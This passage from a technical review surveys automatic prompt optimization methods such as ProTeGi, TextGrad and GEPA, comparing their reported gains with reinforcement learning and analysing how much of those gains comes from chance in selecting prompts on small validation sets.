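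GAAPO's tests also show a drawback of large populations. With a budget of about 25,000 model calls, twenty prompts over 25 generations scored 0.50 on one set of examples and 0.42 on another, while fifty prompts over ten generations scored 0.68 and 0.46. Sécheresse and colleagues are inconsistent about which set is the validation set, but the higher scores almost certainly come from the set used for selection. If so, the larger population gained 18 points on the examples used to choose the prompt and only 4 on the others.

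Zhuravlev and colleagues kept populations and crossover and added reflection, in which a model writes hints before each change. They also noticed that even large models could score decently with prompts partly or wholly irrelevant to the task. To prevent such prompts, they give the optimizer model a short task description at every crossover and mutation, a stronger measure than Promptbreeder's occasional restart. They report that this nearly always produces prompts that make sense for the task. On classification, their average lead over the best earlier method was 6.6% with a small model but only 1% with Gemma 3 27B.

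Researchers mostly stopped evolving the rewriting instructions themselves, but the practice has come back in a different form. *SePO* (2026) names Promptbreeder as its closest precedent, calls its self-reference "bounded", and puts the agent that writes the prompts into the population. *Evolutionary System Prompt Learning for Reinforcement Learning in LLMs* (2026) applies mutation and crossover to system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before any user's message, while reinforcement learning changes the model's weights. According to *What Should the Reflector See?* (2026), AlphaEvolve, a system that searches for better algorithms, applies the same kind of loop to code.

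The 2023 scores no longer mean much. Promptbreeder needed one to two thousand rounds of scoring, each on 100 questions, to bring PaLM 2-L to 83.9% on GSM8K, and GPT-4o later scored 92% with a single plain prompt. A bad prompt can still lower a score sharply. *ESPO* (2026) reports that Qwen3 32B, an open model, scored 15% on GSM8K with the default prompt and 91.4% after optimization. In a model that strong, a gap that large probably comes mostly from the form of the answer, as with the shop's bare word "billing", rather than from arithmetic.

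## Rewriting prompts from criticism: ProTeGi to GEPA, 2023 to 2026

When a prompt scores 15% because the answers are in the wrong form, the score alone doesn't reveal the cause to the optimizer model, but a few of the failed answers would. APE, OPRO and EvoPrompt never show the optimizer model the target model's mistakes. From 2023, other methods added reflection, so that each rewrite began with a written criticism of the prompt based mainly on those mistakes.

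### From error to criticism to edit

*Automatic Prompt Optimization with "Gradient Descent" and Beam Search* (2023) introduced ProTeGi, which borrows its vocabulary from numerical optimization. In AutoPrompt, the gradient was a list of numbers that showed which way to move a token's embedding. In ProTeGi, the "gradient" is a written criticism of the prompt, and the optimizer model takes a step by editing the prompt to meet it. In the shop, one cycle might go like this:

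- Error: the target model files "My parcel came but you charged me twice" under delivery, but the label is billing.
- Criticism: the prompt doesn't explain what to do when a message mentions two topics.
- Edit: the optimizer model adds "If a message mentions several topics, choose the one the customer wants put right."

The optimizer model could instead have written the overly broad rule described earlier, that any message mentioning a charge belongs to billing. ProTeGi therefore writes many candidates and tests them. *Introducing MAPO* (2024), which extends the method, gives typical settings. The program runs each prompt on 64 examples, collects four criticisms, and has the optimizer model edit the prompt and paraphrase the edited versions. It keeps the best four prompts and repeats this for six rounds. According to Sécheresse and colleagues, the program saves model calls by using a bandit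 algorithm to divide small test batches between new candidates and those that have done well so far.

*TextGrad* (2024) extends the idea to systems with several model calls. Suppose the shop has one model summarize each message and a second model file the summary. The second model may choose the wrong team only because the summary left out the double charge. TextGrad starts with a criticism of the final answer and works backwards. At each step, a model reads a piece of text, the output the system produced from it and the criticism of that output, then writes a criticism of the original text. In this example, it would criticize the summary for omitting the double charge, then the summarizer's prompt for not asking for every complaint. The procedure is modeled on backpropagation, which computes gradients backwards through the layers of a neural network.

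### How GEPA works

GEPA, short for Genetic-Pareto, combines written criticism with a population of prompts. Agrawal and colleagues released it in 2025 and presented it at a machine learning conference, ICLR, in 2026. A run goes as follows:

1. The program divides the training data into a feedback set and a validation set. It scores the seed prompt on every validation example and puts it in a pool.
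2. It draws a parent from the pool. If the system contains several prompts, it works on one of them at a time, in rotation.
3. It runs the system on a minibatch of three random feedback examples and records the execution traces, which are the inputs, reasoning, tool calls and outputs along the way.
4. A feedback function, written by people for each task, returns a score and an explanation.
5. The optimizer model reads the current prompt, the traces and the explanations, and writes a new prompt.
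6. The program runs the new prompt on the same three examples and discards it unless the average score rises.
7. If the score does rise, the program scores the new prompt on the whole validation set and adds it to the pool.
8. When the budget runs out, the program returns the prompt with the highest average on the validation set.

The explanation in step 4 can contain far more than a score. For questions that require searching several documents, the feedback function lists the documents the system has yet to find. For code, it can pass on the compiler's error messages. Whoever writes this function can therefore influence the prompts through both the score used to select them and the text used to revise them.

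The meta-prompt also influences the prompts GEPA produces. *Communication between Frozen Large Language Models via Prompt Optimization* (2026) reproduces the opening of GEPA's default template, which contains the current instruction, some examples with feedback, and a request for a new instruction. The rest of the template includes a request for "niche and domain specific factual information", because the assistant may not have it in future. This request is probably one reason GEPA's prompts end up much longer than their seeds.

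A single reflection can improve a prompt a lot. In the PUPA task, a trusted model rewrites a user's question before sending it to a more powerful outside model, and the score combines the quality of the response with how little personal information leaks. The two-sentence seed prompt scored 82.3. The first successful rewrite of this prompt, which told the model to generalize or omit names, dates, places and web links, scored 91.0. Later rewrites reached 94.4 and 94.7.

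### How a specialist survives

GEPA chooses parents by their results on individual examples. Suppose the pool contains three prompts and the validation set contains three messages, with 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

| Prompt | "You charged me twice" | "Where is my parcel?" | "Can I send this jacket back?" | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.67 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.33 |
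| C | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.33 |

For each message, the program lists the prompts with the highest score. A and C are on the first list, A is on the second, and B is on the third. The program then removes every prompt that another one dominates, meaning that the other does at least as well on every message and better on at least one. A dominates C, so the program removes C. Nothing dominates B, because no other prompt gets the jacket right. A is now on two lists and B on one, so the next parent is A with probability 2/3 and B with probability 1/3.

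B and C have the same average, but only B can still have offspring. B may contain a good line about returns that A lacks, and if a later reflection adds rules for billing and delivery, B's child could get all three messages right. GEPA can't paste B's line into A, because its optional merge step combines branches that improved different prompts within the same system and does nothing when there is only one prompt. B could also have survived by luck, since one lucky answer to a message that the others got wrong is enough.

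Agrawal and colleagues compared three rules for choosing the parent prompt on four tasks with the small open model Qwen3 8B, leaving the rest of GEPA unchanged. Always choosing the best prompt, as TextGrad does, raised the average score by 6.05 points over the seed prompts. Keeping the best four, as ProTeGi does, raised it by 5.11 points, and GEPA's own rule raised it by 12.44 points. In the search they illustrate, always choosing the best prompt produced one improvement, and the rest of the budget went to trying to refine it.

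### GEPA against reinforcement learning and MIPROv2

Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with two quite different methods. GRPO is a form of reinforcement learning that changes a model's weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely. MIPROv2 leaves the weights alone and searches over combinations of instructions and worked examples, using a statistical model of earlier scores to choose which to try next. These are the test scores for Qwen3 8B:

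| Task | Seed prompt | GRPO | MIPROv2 | GEPA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HotpotQA (answering questions from several documents) | 42.3 | 43.3 | 55.3 | 62.3 |
| HoVer (finding the documents needed to check a claim) | 35.3 | 38.7 | 47.3 | 52.3 |
| IFBench (obeying precise constraints on the answer) | 36.9 | 35.9 | 36.2 | 38.6 |
| PUPA (protecting personal information) | 80.8 | 86.7 | 81.6 | 91.9 |
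| AIME-2025 (competition mathematics) | 27.3 | 38.0 | 20.0 | 32.0 |
| LiveBench-Math (mathematics) | 48.7 | 51.3 | 46.6 | 52.0 |
| Average | 45.2 | 48.9 | 47.8 | 54.9 |

GRPO used 24,000 rollouts (scored runs of the system) per task. GEPA used between 1,839 and 7,051, mostly for validation. Its optimizer model needed only 79 to 737 training rollouts to reach the best prompt.

GEPA's lead over GRPO comes mostly from the two document-search tasks, where it was ahead by 19.0 and 13.7 points. Its average lead on the other four is 0.7 points. In the search tasks, GEPA's optimizer model received the names of the missing documents, while GRPO received only a score. The comparison supports written feedback most strongly where the feedback contains a lot of information. GRPO won on AIME-2025 by six points, but that test has only 30 problems, each attempted five times, so the lead amounts to less than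 two problems. The budget also favoured GEPA, because GRPO had fewer rollouts than the hundreds of thousands that some recent reinforcement learning projects use.

On GPT-4.1 mini, a commercial model whose weights outsiders can't retrain, the average score was 53.0 with the seed prompts, 58.7 with MIPROv2, 59.1 with TextGrad and 65.2 with GEPA. GEPA led on all six tasks, though by less than a point on three of them. The prompts GEPA had written for Qwen3 8B beat the seed prompts by an average of 9.0 points on GPT-4.1 mini, more than TextGrad or MIPROv2 gained by optimizing on that model directly.

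The same loop can make a prompt worse if the score rewards that. Agrawal and colleagues reversed the score and required only that the prompt still describe the task correctly. GEPA's optimizer model inserted trivia, such as "honey never spoils", between the instructions for formatting the answer. GPT-5 Mini's accuracy on AIME-2025 fell from 76% to 10% because it ended most responses with the placeholder from the format instruction.

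### A rerun in 2026

In *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps*, Giummarra, Baglieri and colleagues (2026) ran the official GEPA software on two newer open models, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3.8-27B, starting from one-line seed prompts and using Claude Opus 4.8 as the optimizer model. On 250 held-out competition mathematics problems, GEPA raised accuracy from 85.2% to 90.8% for DeepSeek and from 82.8% to 90.4% for Qwen. On HotpotQA, DeepSeek's score fell by an insignificant 0.6 points, and no rewrite beat the seed for Qwen, so GEPA returned the seed unchanged.

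Their version of HotpotQA left much less for an instruction to improve, because it gave the model ten paragraphs that already contained the answer, whereas the 2025 system had to find its documents. A hand-written prompt with more detailed advice did significantly worse than the one-line seed prompt on both models.

DeepSeek's winning mathematics prompt took two reflections. The first added instructions to output only the boxed answer and to prefer exact values to decimals. The second specified the form of multiple-choice answers. The validation score rose from 0.859 to 0.868 and then to 0.919. Another rewrite scored 0.912 but did better than the winner on some problems, so it stayed available as a parent, like prompt B above. Much of the added advice concerns the form of the answer, and the share of answers that the scoring program could read rose from 90.4% to 94.0%. DeepSeek therefore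 probably solved fewer extra problems than its 5.6-point gain suggests. The source of Qwen's gain is less clear. The gain was largest in intermediate algebra, from 63.5% to 92.3%, but that category has only 52 problems. Each result also comes from a single optimization run.

### Does criticism act like a gradient?

A true gradient depends on the training answers, so if they are replaced with wrong ones, the steps lead towards the wrong answers and performance on the real task collapses. Melcer, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization*, tested whether the same is true of written criticism. They used Claude 3.7 Sonnet on expert-level science questions, logic puzzles about who is lying, and arithmetic with made-up operators. Each run took ten steps through 30 training questions, three at a time.

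In some runs, the researchers told the optimizer model that the correct answer was something else, such as the next option in a multiple-choice question. Test accuracy did not fall significantly on any of the three sets. In other runs, they left out the correct answers, and accuracy fell significantly only on the logic puzzles, and only when the program adopted every rewrite without testing it. The settings without testing had 30 runs each, enough to detect a large effect about four times in five, so a small loss from wrong answers remains possible. The settings that tested rewrites on validation questions had only five runs each, so a large loss could easily have gone undetected.

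Training for longer did not look like gradient descent either. After ten passes through the 30 questions, accuracy on them was about the same as after the first pass. The prompts also did not pick up the wrong answers, although each question always came with the same one. This is consistent with the earlier finding that criticism of a single error can make a prompt too specific, because a prompt can contain a bad rule from one example without storing thirty answers.

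Melcer and colleagues think the criticism mostly produces general advice about format and method, which the optimizer model can write without knowing the right answers. Two other results fit this explanation. When they asked a model to improve the prompt without showing it any data, accuracy rose significantly on the science questions and the arithmetic. Merely rephrasing the prompt didn't help. Feedback still had some value. On the arithmetic, training with it beat improving the prompt without data, as it did on the logic puzzles when the program didn't test its rewrites.

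One of their best prompts came from a false criticism. In the logic puzzles, "unknown" is occasionally the right answer, but the target model gave it far too often. In this run, a language model judged the answers without seeing the key. When the target model answered "unknown" for all three people in one puzzle, the judge replied that all three were telling the truth. This was wrong, because the status of one of them couldn't be determined. The next criticism included the false claim that such puzzles always have definite answers. The optimizer model then wrote a prompt section that repeated this claim in capitals and told the target model never to accept "unknown" prematurely.

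Only this one of the prompt's eight sections mattered when the researchers added or removed sections one at a time. It works because "unknown" is rarely correct, so a target model scores better if it almost never gives that answer. In runs that used the real answer key, the criticism had to allow for puzzles with no definite answer. The resulting prompts gave milder advice, which the target model often ignored, and scored lower. Luck letters also made false claims that helped them survive, but this prompt's false claim helped by raising a test score.

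Some of the improvement also came from testing several rewrites and keeping the best. In a follow-up on the logic puzzles, choosing among five rewrites at each step did significantly better than adopting each new rewrite automatically, but testing a single rewrite against the old prompt did not. This suggests that the benefit came mainly from having more chances to find a good prompt.

These experiments are evidence against the explanation that ProTeGi and TextGrad give for their success, but not against the methods themselves, which usually improved the prompts. They are weaker evidence about GEPA, which Melcer and colleagues didn't test. GEPA doesn't rely on the gradient analogy, and a false list of missing documents might well do more harm than a false multiple-choice answer.

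### What the optimizer model needs to see

GEPA picks its three feedback examples at random, and *AdaGEPA* (2026) points out that they therefore don't target the parent prompt's weaknesses. If the parent already gets 80% of messages right, three random messages contain no error about half the time ($0.8^3 \approx 0.51$). The optimizer model then has no mistake to read, and with right-or-wrong scoring no rewrite can pass step 6, because the parent already has a perfect score. AdaGEPA replaces some of the random examples with ones that show the parent's weaknesses.

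*What Should the Reflector See?* measured how much the choice of examples matters. It compared nine ways of running a GEPA-like search on five datasets, with Qwen3.5-9B as both target and optimizer. The seed prompts averaged 45.9% on the test questions. These are the average changes for five of the nine:

| What the optimizer model read | How the program filtered rewrites | Test gain |
| --- | --- | --- |
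| Only failures | Tested on three examples first | +8.0 |
| A mix of failures and successes, balanced on purpose | Tested on three examples first | +7.5 |
| Random examples | Tested on three examples first | +3.6 |
| No examples | Tested on three examples first | +4.5 |
| No examples | No first test | +1.4 |

Showing the optimizer model only failures did best overall, mostly because of one mathematics dataset, where accuracy rose from 34.0% to 67.7%. On the other four datasets, the average gain from showing failures was 1.5 points, compared with 2.5 when the optimizer model saw no examples but had its rewrites tested. Showing random examples, GEPA's default, did slightly worse overall than showing none and applying the same test. The study ran each search only once, so differences of a point or two may not replicate.

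Reading the target model's failures clearly helped on that mathematics dataset. The study plausibly suggests that this was because the failures led to reusable ways of working through problems. On graduate-level science questions, where the model may lack the knowledge, no strategy that changed the prompt improved it. Elsewhere, trying rewrites and keeping the good ones provided a fair part of the benefit, as it did in Melcer and colleagues' logic puzzles.

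### When the seed is defective

A reflecting model can fix only the causes it identifies. *Reflection in the Dark* (Liu, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reports a case where it never identified the right one. GEPA's official seed prompt for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, specifies two labelled output fields, with the final answer before the working, so the target model has to answer before it has done any reasoning.

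With Qwen3-4B as the target and Qwen3-8B as the optimizer, GEPA lowered this seed's score from 23.81% to 13.50%. When the researchers put the fields in the right order by hand, the seed scored 85.59% and GEPA raised it to 86.53%. In the failed runs, the optimizer model's suggestions were step-by-step work, more careful arithmetic and a clearer output format. Liu and colleagues sorted its diagnoses into categories and found that none concerned the order of the fields. The wrong answers looked like arithmetic errors, so a reader would naturally give advice about arithmetic.

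GEPA's selection didn't prevent the damage. The seed prompt stays in the pool and the program returns the prompt with the best validation average, so the 13.50% prompt must have scored at least as well as the seed on the validation questions, though it did much worse on the test questions.

The order of the fields doesn't explain everything. A one-sentence seed with no fields scored only 20.67%, and GEPA raised that only to 21.68%. When GPT-4o-mini replaced Qwen3-8B as the optimizer, it never identified the order of the fields as a problem either, and the prompt it produced scored 23.43%, about the same as the seed. Liu and colleagues conclude from this that the blind spot comes from language models' priors about what goes wrong, rather than a lack of ability. But both optimizers are small models, far behind the best ones of late 2026, so this is weak evidence that a stronger model would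 miss the problem too.

A stronger target model can also hide such a defect. When Liu and colleagues optimized the same seed on GPT-4.1 mini, the resulting prompt scored 22.74% on Qwen3-4B. They explain that the stronger model could cope with the reversed fields, so the scores gave GEPA no reason to change them. Promptbreeder's prompts similarly kept a harmless mistake, calling everyday-knowledge questions "math word problems", but the reversed fields became harmful when the prompt moved to another model.

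The paper's method, VISTA, separates diagnosis from rewriting. One model proposes several causes for the prompt's failures, mostly from a list of common faults that people compiled, and another rewrites the prompt for each cause. The program keeps the version that improves results most on a small batch of examples. Starting from the defective seed, VISTA reached 87.57%, but only 22.97% without the list, so most of the recovery came from human knowledge about structural faults of this kind.

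GEPA can recover from a bad seed prompt when the errors make the cause visible. *ESPO* tested prompt optimizers on seven datasets, starting from deliberately weak prompts that averaged 31.12%. GEPA raised the average to 70.91%, and ESPO's own method, which also uses reflection, reached 74.67%. A method that only added worked examples ended slightly below the seeds, at 29.65%. One of the weak seeds told the model to lean towards "negative" when classifying tweets. A reflecting model that sees cheerful tweets labelled "negative" can easily trace the errors to that instruction.

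## How much of the measured gain is chance

Many reported gains from prompt optimizers are only a few points, measured on a few dozen or a few hundred examples. Luck can produce gains of that size even when every candidate prompt is equally good.

### The best of ten equal prompts

Suppose the shop's optimizer model writes ten versions of the sorting instruction, and each would sort 70% of all messages correctly. The program scores each version on 30 labelled messages. The standard error of one such score is

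$$\sqrt{\frac{0.7 \times 0.3}{30}} \approx 0.084$$

or 8.4 percentage points. The highest of ten independent draws from a normal distribution lies, on average, 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. The winning version therefore appears to score about 83%, and the 13-point lead is entirely luck. No single score is biased, but the program keeps the highest, which has usually had good luck. With 300 messages, the standard error falls to 2.6 points and the winner appears to score about 74%.

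These figures assume that each version gets its own messages. In practice, the program scores all ten versions on the same 30 messages, which lowers the excess. If several of those messages happen to be hard, all ten scores fall together and their order doesn't change. If the results of any two versions on the same message have a correlation of 0.5, the excess is multiplied by $\sqrt{1-0.5}$ and falls from 13 points to about 9.

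Real candidates also differ in quality, so part of the winner's lead is genuine. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, calculate how large that part is. If $s$ is the standard deviation of the candidates' true accuracies and $e$ is the standard error that the candidates don't share, the genuine fraction of the winner's lead over the average candidate is

$$h^2 = \frac{s^2}{s^2 + e^2}$$

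Animal breeders use the same formula to predict how much of a selected parent's advantage its offspring will inherit. Suppose the ten versions' true accuracies have a standard deviation of 4 points. With 30 messages, $h^2$ is about 0.19, so the winner scores about 14 points above the average, but its true accuracy is less than 3 points above average. With 300 messages, the winner's measured lead is smaller, at about 7 points, but its true lead is larger, at 5 points.

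### Overstated gains in real runs

Hu and Tang had small Qwen models rewrite their own instructions for three tasks: sorting questions into 50 types (TREC), sorting bank customers' queries (Banking77) and solving school mathematics problems (GSM8K). In each round, the model wrote four new versions, and the program adopted the best if it outscored the current instruction. They wrote down their design and hypotheses before the main runs, repeated each setting eight times, and tested the final instructions on 600 unused examples. When the program used 16 examples to select instructions, the final instruction's selection score was 13 to 20 points higher than its accuracy on those 600. With 256 selection examples, it was 1 to 5 points higher.

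Selecting a rewrite because of a lucky score can also make the prompt worse. In earlier runs where the researchers tested every candidate on 600 examples, the first rewrite of a one-sentence instruction often helped, but only 4% to 39% of later rewrites did. A rewrite that is truly one standard error worse than its parent still scores higher about 16% of the time, and when it does, it appears about half a standard error better on average. In Banking77 runs with 16 examples, the average reported gain was 12.5 points, but the runs ended 0.6 points below the starting instruction.

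A larger selection set led to better instructions on TREC, where the smaller model's held-out gain rose from 13.7 to 24.2 points. It didn't help on GSM8K, where no setting gained more than 3.1 points. Stricter rules for accepting a rewrite didn't help either, and requiring a statistically significant improvement lowered the TREC results by 7.4 and 12.3 points for the two models tested. Hu and Tang suspect that reusing the same examples already makes the program strict, because a prompt with a lucky score is hard to beat, but their experiments don't isolate this effect.

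They then ran GEPA with Qwen3.5-4B as the target model and only 16 validation examples. These are the average gains, in points:

| Task and starting prompt | Gain on the 16 validation examples | Gain on 600 held-out examples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| TREC, simple seed | 38.8 | 19.2 |
| Banking77, simple seed | 18.8 | 1.2 |
| GSM8K, simple seed | 6.2 | −0.9 |
| TREC, GEPA's own earlier best | 25.0 | 1.6 |
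| Banking77, GEPA's own earlier best | 25.0 | 4.1 |

This bias affects anyone who relies on GEPA's own validation score, but not GEPA's published results, which come from separate test sets. Using 256 validation examples nearly removed the overstatement but didn't improve the prompts GEPA returned, probably because each candidate then needed sixteen times as many calls and GEPA tried far fewer candidates.

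Giummarra and colleagues estimated how much gain luck alone would produce. They took the score differences between the winning prompt and the seed on each validation example, flipped their signs at random to imitate prompts no better than the seed, and recorded the best result from as many imitations as the program had tried prompts. On HotpotQA with DeepSeek V4 Flash, the typical gain from luck was 2.6 points. GEPA's validation gain was 1.3 points, and its prompt didn't improve the test score. On competition mathematics, GEPA gained 6.0 points, which beat 95% of the imitations, and the improvement held on the test questions.

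The same researchers also ran SkillOpt, which edits a page of instructions placed before the prompt. On mathematics, it gained 6.0 points on its selection examples, where luck alone would typically have given 6.2, and only 0.4 points on the test. On HotpotQA with Qwen, one accepted edit raised the selection score from 0.620 to 0.776, but the test score was 3.2 points lower than the plain prompt's. The plain prompt scored 0.82 on the test questions, so the edit may mostly have repaired a poor starting page.

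Small development sets can also hide real differences between prompts. In *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026), two prompts each got 16 of 24 development examples right but differed by 8.3 points on 120 new ones.

### What each edit repairs and breaks

When a program scores two prompts on the same examples, only the examples where one prompt is right and the other wrong provide information about their difference. Mitra and Mahmud (*Beyond Aggregate Accuracy*, 2026) used GPT-5 to rewrite prompts for GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 mini, then counted these examples on five benchmarks. A repaired example goes from wrong to right after the rewrite, and a broken one goes from right to wrong.

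On 49 questions about whether a statement counts as hearsay under American law, the optimized prompt for GPT-4o mini corrected eight wrong answers and made nine right answers wrong. Accuracy fell by two percentage points, or one question, although 17 results had changed. For GPT-4.1 mini, the prompt corrected seven answers and made six wrong. In five of the nine combinations of benchmark and model, the number of changed results was at least five times the net change.

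These counts also allow a simple significance test. If two prompts are equally good, each changed result is as likely to be a repair as a breakage, so seven repairs and six breakages are consistent with chance. On PUPA, the task of protecting personal information, GPT-4.1 mini's new prompt repaired ten results and broke none. A split that uneven, in either direction, would happen by chance about once in 500 trials. On IFBench, which tests precise instructions, the same model had 12 repairs and two breakages. Only these two of the nine combinations pass the usual 5% threshold. Accuracy also rose in five of the others, and some of those gains may be real, but the test sets were too small to show it.

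Some changes probably had nothing to do with the prompt, because a few answers also changed when the researchers reran an unchanged prompt. Across the 17 runs that produced a new prompt, accuracy rose by an average of 7.9 points on the validation examples and 5.2 on the test examples. The researchers also tried telling the optimizer model which examples its last edit had repaired or broken. On the hearsay questions, this cut the changed results in its working set from 5.2 to 3.1 per round, but test accuracy fell by more than five points either way. In a separate check, they deliberately gave the optimizer model the test examples as feedback, and accuracy was 95.3% instead of 73.4%.

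### A bound that favours short, fluent prompts

Learning theory offers guarantees that hold however many prompts a program tries. *Understanding prompt engineering may not require rethinking generalization* (2023) applied one of them, a PAC-Bayes bound, to prompts for an image classifier. The name combines "probably approximately correct" with Bayes, because the bound uses a prior, a probability assigned to every prompt before anyone sees the examples. Here the prior $P(p)$ is the probability that a language model would write the prompt $p$. For a single chosen prompt and $m$ examples, a standard form of the bound states that, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

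$$\text{true error}(p) \;\le\; \text{measured error}(p) + \sqrt{\frac{-\ln P(p) + \ln(m/\delta)}{2m}}$$

A simpler argument explains most of this formula. For one prompt fixed in advance, the chance that its measured error is too low by more than $\varepsilon$ is at most $e^{-2m\varepsilon^2}$. To cover every possible prompt at once, we keep the sum of these chances to at most $\delta$ by giving each prompt a share of $\delta$ proportional to $P(p)$. An improbable prompt gets a tiny share, so it needs a wide margin $\varepsilon$.

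The margin is narrower for short prompts because every extra token multiplies $P(p)$ by a number below one. It is narrower for fluent prompts because a language model gives each predictable token a probability closer to one. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (Madras, Safyan and Zhang, 2025) gives figures for a task of recognizing hate speech. When a language model first reads an introductory text that mentions the task, $-\ln P$ is 17.4 for "Is this hate speech?" and 83.3 for a long definition listing race, religion and other characteristics. It would be about 54 for a garbled string of five tokens if the model gave all 50,265 tokens in OPT's vocabulary equal probability. With 160 examples and $\delta = 0.1$, the formula above adds 28 percentage points to the measured error for the short question, 44 for the garbled string and 53 for the definition.

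Madras and colleagues used Gemini 2.0 Flash to run a ProTeGi search that minimized a related bound instead of the measured error. The search found "Is this hate speech?", which had a guaranteed error below 46.8% and a test error of 11.2%. Minimizing the measured error alone produced the long definition, which had the lowest measured error, 8.7%, but a test error of 14.1%. This fits the idea that penalizing improbable prompts reduces overfitting, but the confidence intervals of all the test errors overlapped, and the study used one dataset.

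A loose bound is also not evidence that a prompt will do badly. The bound for the definition was above 100%, which guarantees nothing, but the definition's test error was close to that of a simple hand-written question. With a few hundred examples, the formula would guarantee nothing for GEPA's page-long prompts, but many of their gains hold on new examples.

Acharya, Studans and colleagues (2026) found the same limit in their own method, *SPLICE*. It divides a prompt into sections and keeps the best few versions after each round. It scores each version once and stores the result. The researchers point out that, by definition, the best stored score can never fall, and that a prompt with a lucky score keeps it for the rest of the run.

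They also derived a bound for the whole search. Validation scores affect which prompts the optimizer model writes next, so the proof has to count every prompt the search could have reached, including those it never scored. At their sample sizes, the resulting margin is wider than 24 points, more than any of SPLICE's leads over other methods. Scoring the surviving prompts again on fresh examples would avoid stale scores, but they calculate that this would take about 58,000 examples per round to limit the risk of losing more than one point of true accuracy to 5%.

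Acharya and colleagues acknowledge that the leading prompt may rank first because of noise, and that its validation score is biased upward. Their test scores don't have this bias because they come from examples the search never used. But SPLICE's largest lead over a published method, 5.1 points on the 30 problems of AIME-2025, is only about one and a half problems.

### Chess puzzles and other comparisons

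A fairer test of optimization uses many runs, a large test set and a task that models can't already solve. *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (Lesort, López de Aberasturi Gómez and colleagues, 2026) uses 1,118 puzzles from the website Lichess, half of them kept for testing. The target model receives a position and a list of legal moves, and solves a puzzle only if it finds every move of the solution. The study ran six optimizers on eight target models, three times each. Gemini 3.5 Flash was the optimizer model for methods that needed one. One optimizer couldn't run on one model, which left 141 runs. Every run began with a one-sentence instruction to find the best move.

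The best result for each model came from whichever optimizer worked best on it:

| Target model | Seed prompt | Best of the optimizers | Significant gain? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o Mini | 5.84 | 5.90 | No |
| Jev 1.13 | 7.27 | 9.30 | Yes |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 8.47 | 10.44 | Yes |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 11.63 | 12.28 | No |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 14.49 | 16.28 | Yes |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | 26.30 | 33.87 | Yes |
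| GPT-5.6 Luna | 31.72 | 31.72 (seed kept) | No |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 31.90 | 32.74 | No |

None of the methods raised the average score of GPT-5.6 Luna, one of the two strongest target models. Two methods returned the seed prompt every time, and a third, which only adds worked examples, lowered the score to 23.20.

The third column is slightly too high because picking the best of six optimizers for each model favors lucky results. But chance can't explain all the gains. Of the 43 combinations in which at least one run changed the prompt, 14 gave a significant improvement, compared with about two expected by luck at the 5% level. Most of the gains are small. Jev, Qwen and DeepSeek each solved about 10 or 11 more of the 559 test puzzles, while Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite solved about 42 more.

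Even real gains were often tied to one model or one form of the task. Lesort and colleagues gave the best prompt found for Flash Lite to the seven other models, and five did worse. But prompts from the weak Jev helped all seven. When three of the improved models played short games against the chess program Stockfish from ten starting positions, the average quality of their moves did not improve significantly.

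In the study by Krazius and colleagues, optimized prompts averaged 0.25 to 0.5 points less than unoptimized ones, a gap too small to show whether optimization helps or hurts. The six test sets contain 1,200 questions in all, so an average has a standard error of about 1.2 points, and the gap amounts to three to six questions. The researchers found no significant difference in any of their eight paired tests, but each test compared only the best configuration on a dataset with the runner-up, so none directly tested whether optimization helps.

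Their other results suggest that labelled examples are more useful in the prompt itself than for optimizing it. Prompts that included the five labelled examples most similar to each question averaged 78.3%, compared with at most 74.25% for prompts optimized on the same pool of examples. On elementary mathematics, the scores were 66.0% and 53.0%.

### Working with a small budget

Scoring prompts accurately takes many model calls, which on a small budget can leave few for trying new prompts. In *How Should a Prompt Optimizer Spend a Tight Budget?*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) allowed each optimizer only 250 calls to the target model. GEPA's first pass over the validation set often used up the budget, and it returned the seed prompt unchanged in 86% of 105 runs. A smaller validation set might have avoided this.

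Their own method, BudgetAPO, measures the noise before it starts. It runs the seed on 16 examples and calculates the standard deviation $\hat\sigma$ of the scores. It then chooses the number of examples

$$n = \left(\frac{\hat\sigma}{0.10}\right)^2$$

to give each score a standard error of about ten points, with a minimum of 10 examples and a maximum of 30. On graduate-level questions, $\hat\sigma$ was about 0.48, which gives 23 examples. On ten examples, the standard error there would have been 15 points. Each added example leaves fewer calls for new candidates. With two candidates per round, ten examples allow eleven rounds and 25 allow only four. The program scores every candidate on the same examples, so it compares them under the same luck.

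BudgetAPO returned the seed in 13% of runs and improved the test score by 4.5 points on average, compared with 2.6 for the best alternative and 1.0 for GEPA. A standard error of ten points is still very large, and 13% of BudgetAPO's new prompts scored more than a point below the seed. Every run also started from "You are a helpful assistant", which was easy to improve on because it doesn't mention the task.

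### When optimization pays

Several gains have held up on examples that played no part in the search. *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (2026) describes a system that searches for sources and writes reports. The optimizer had only 24 validation tasks, but the average score rose from 0.702 to 0.781 on 500 new tasks, all on topics it had not seen. The gain was smaller than on the validation tasks, as expected from the best-of-many bias. A language model assigned the scores, so the test rules out luck with particular tasks but not the possibility that the prompt exploits the judge's preferences.

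Some of the measured gains are far too large to be luck. In Giummarra and colleagues' mathematics test, GEPA's prompt for Qwen corrected 22 wrong answers and made three right answers wrong. Hu and Tang measured held-out gains of about 19 points on TREC.

Optimization helps mainly when the starting prompt leaves out something the target model needs and can use, such as the required answer format or a definition of the categories. Giummarra and colleagues call the gap between the current score and the best score any prompt could achieve "headroom". Nobody can measure it directly, but a strong score from a plain prompt suggests there is little headroom. Qwen3.5-4B already got 95% of GSM8K questions right, and GEPA did not improve its score. A competent prompt also leaves less room for improvement. In Hu and Tang's loops with the same model, the first round produced 90% or more of the final gain.

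Optimizing on a very small training set also risks making the prompt worse. *MAGE* (2026) reports that after optimization on 30 examples, GEPA's prompts scored 34.0% on a test where the seed prompt scored 62.4%. The test had only 50 questions, but a drop of about 14 questions is too large to attribute to chance in the test sample.

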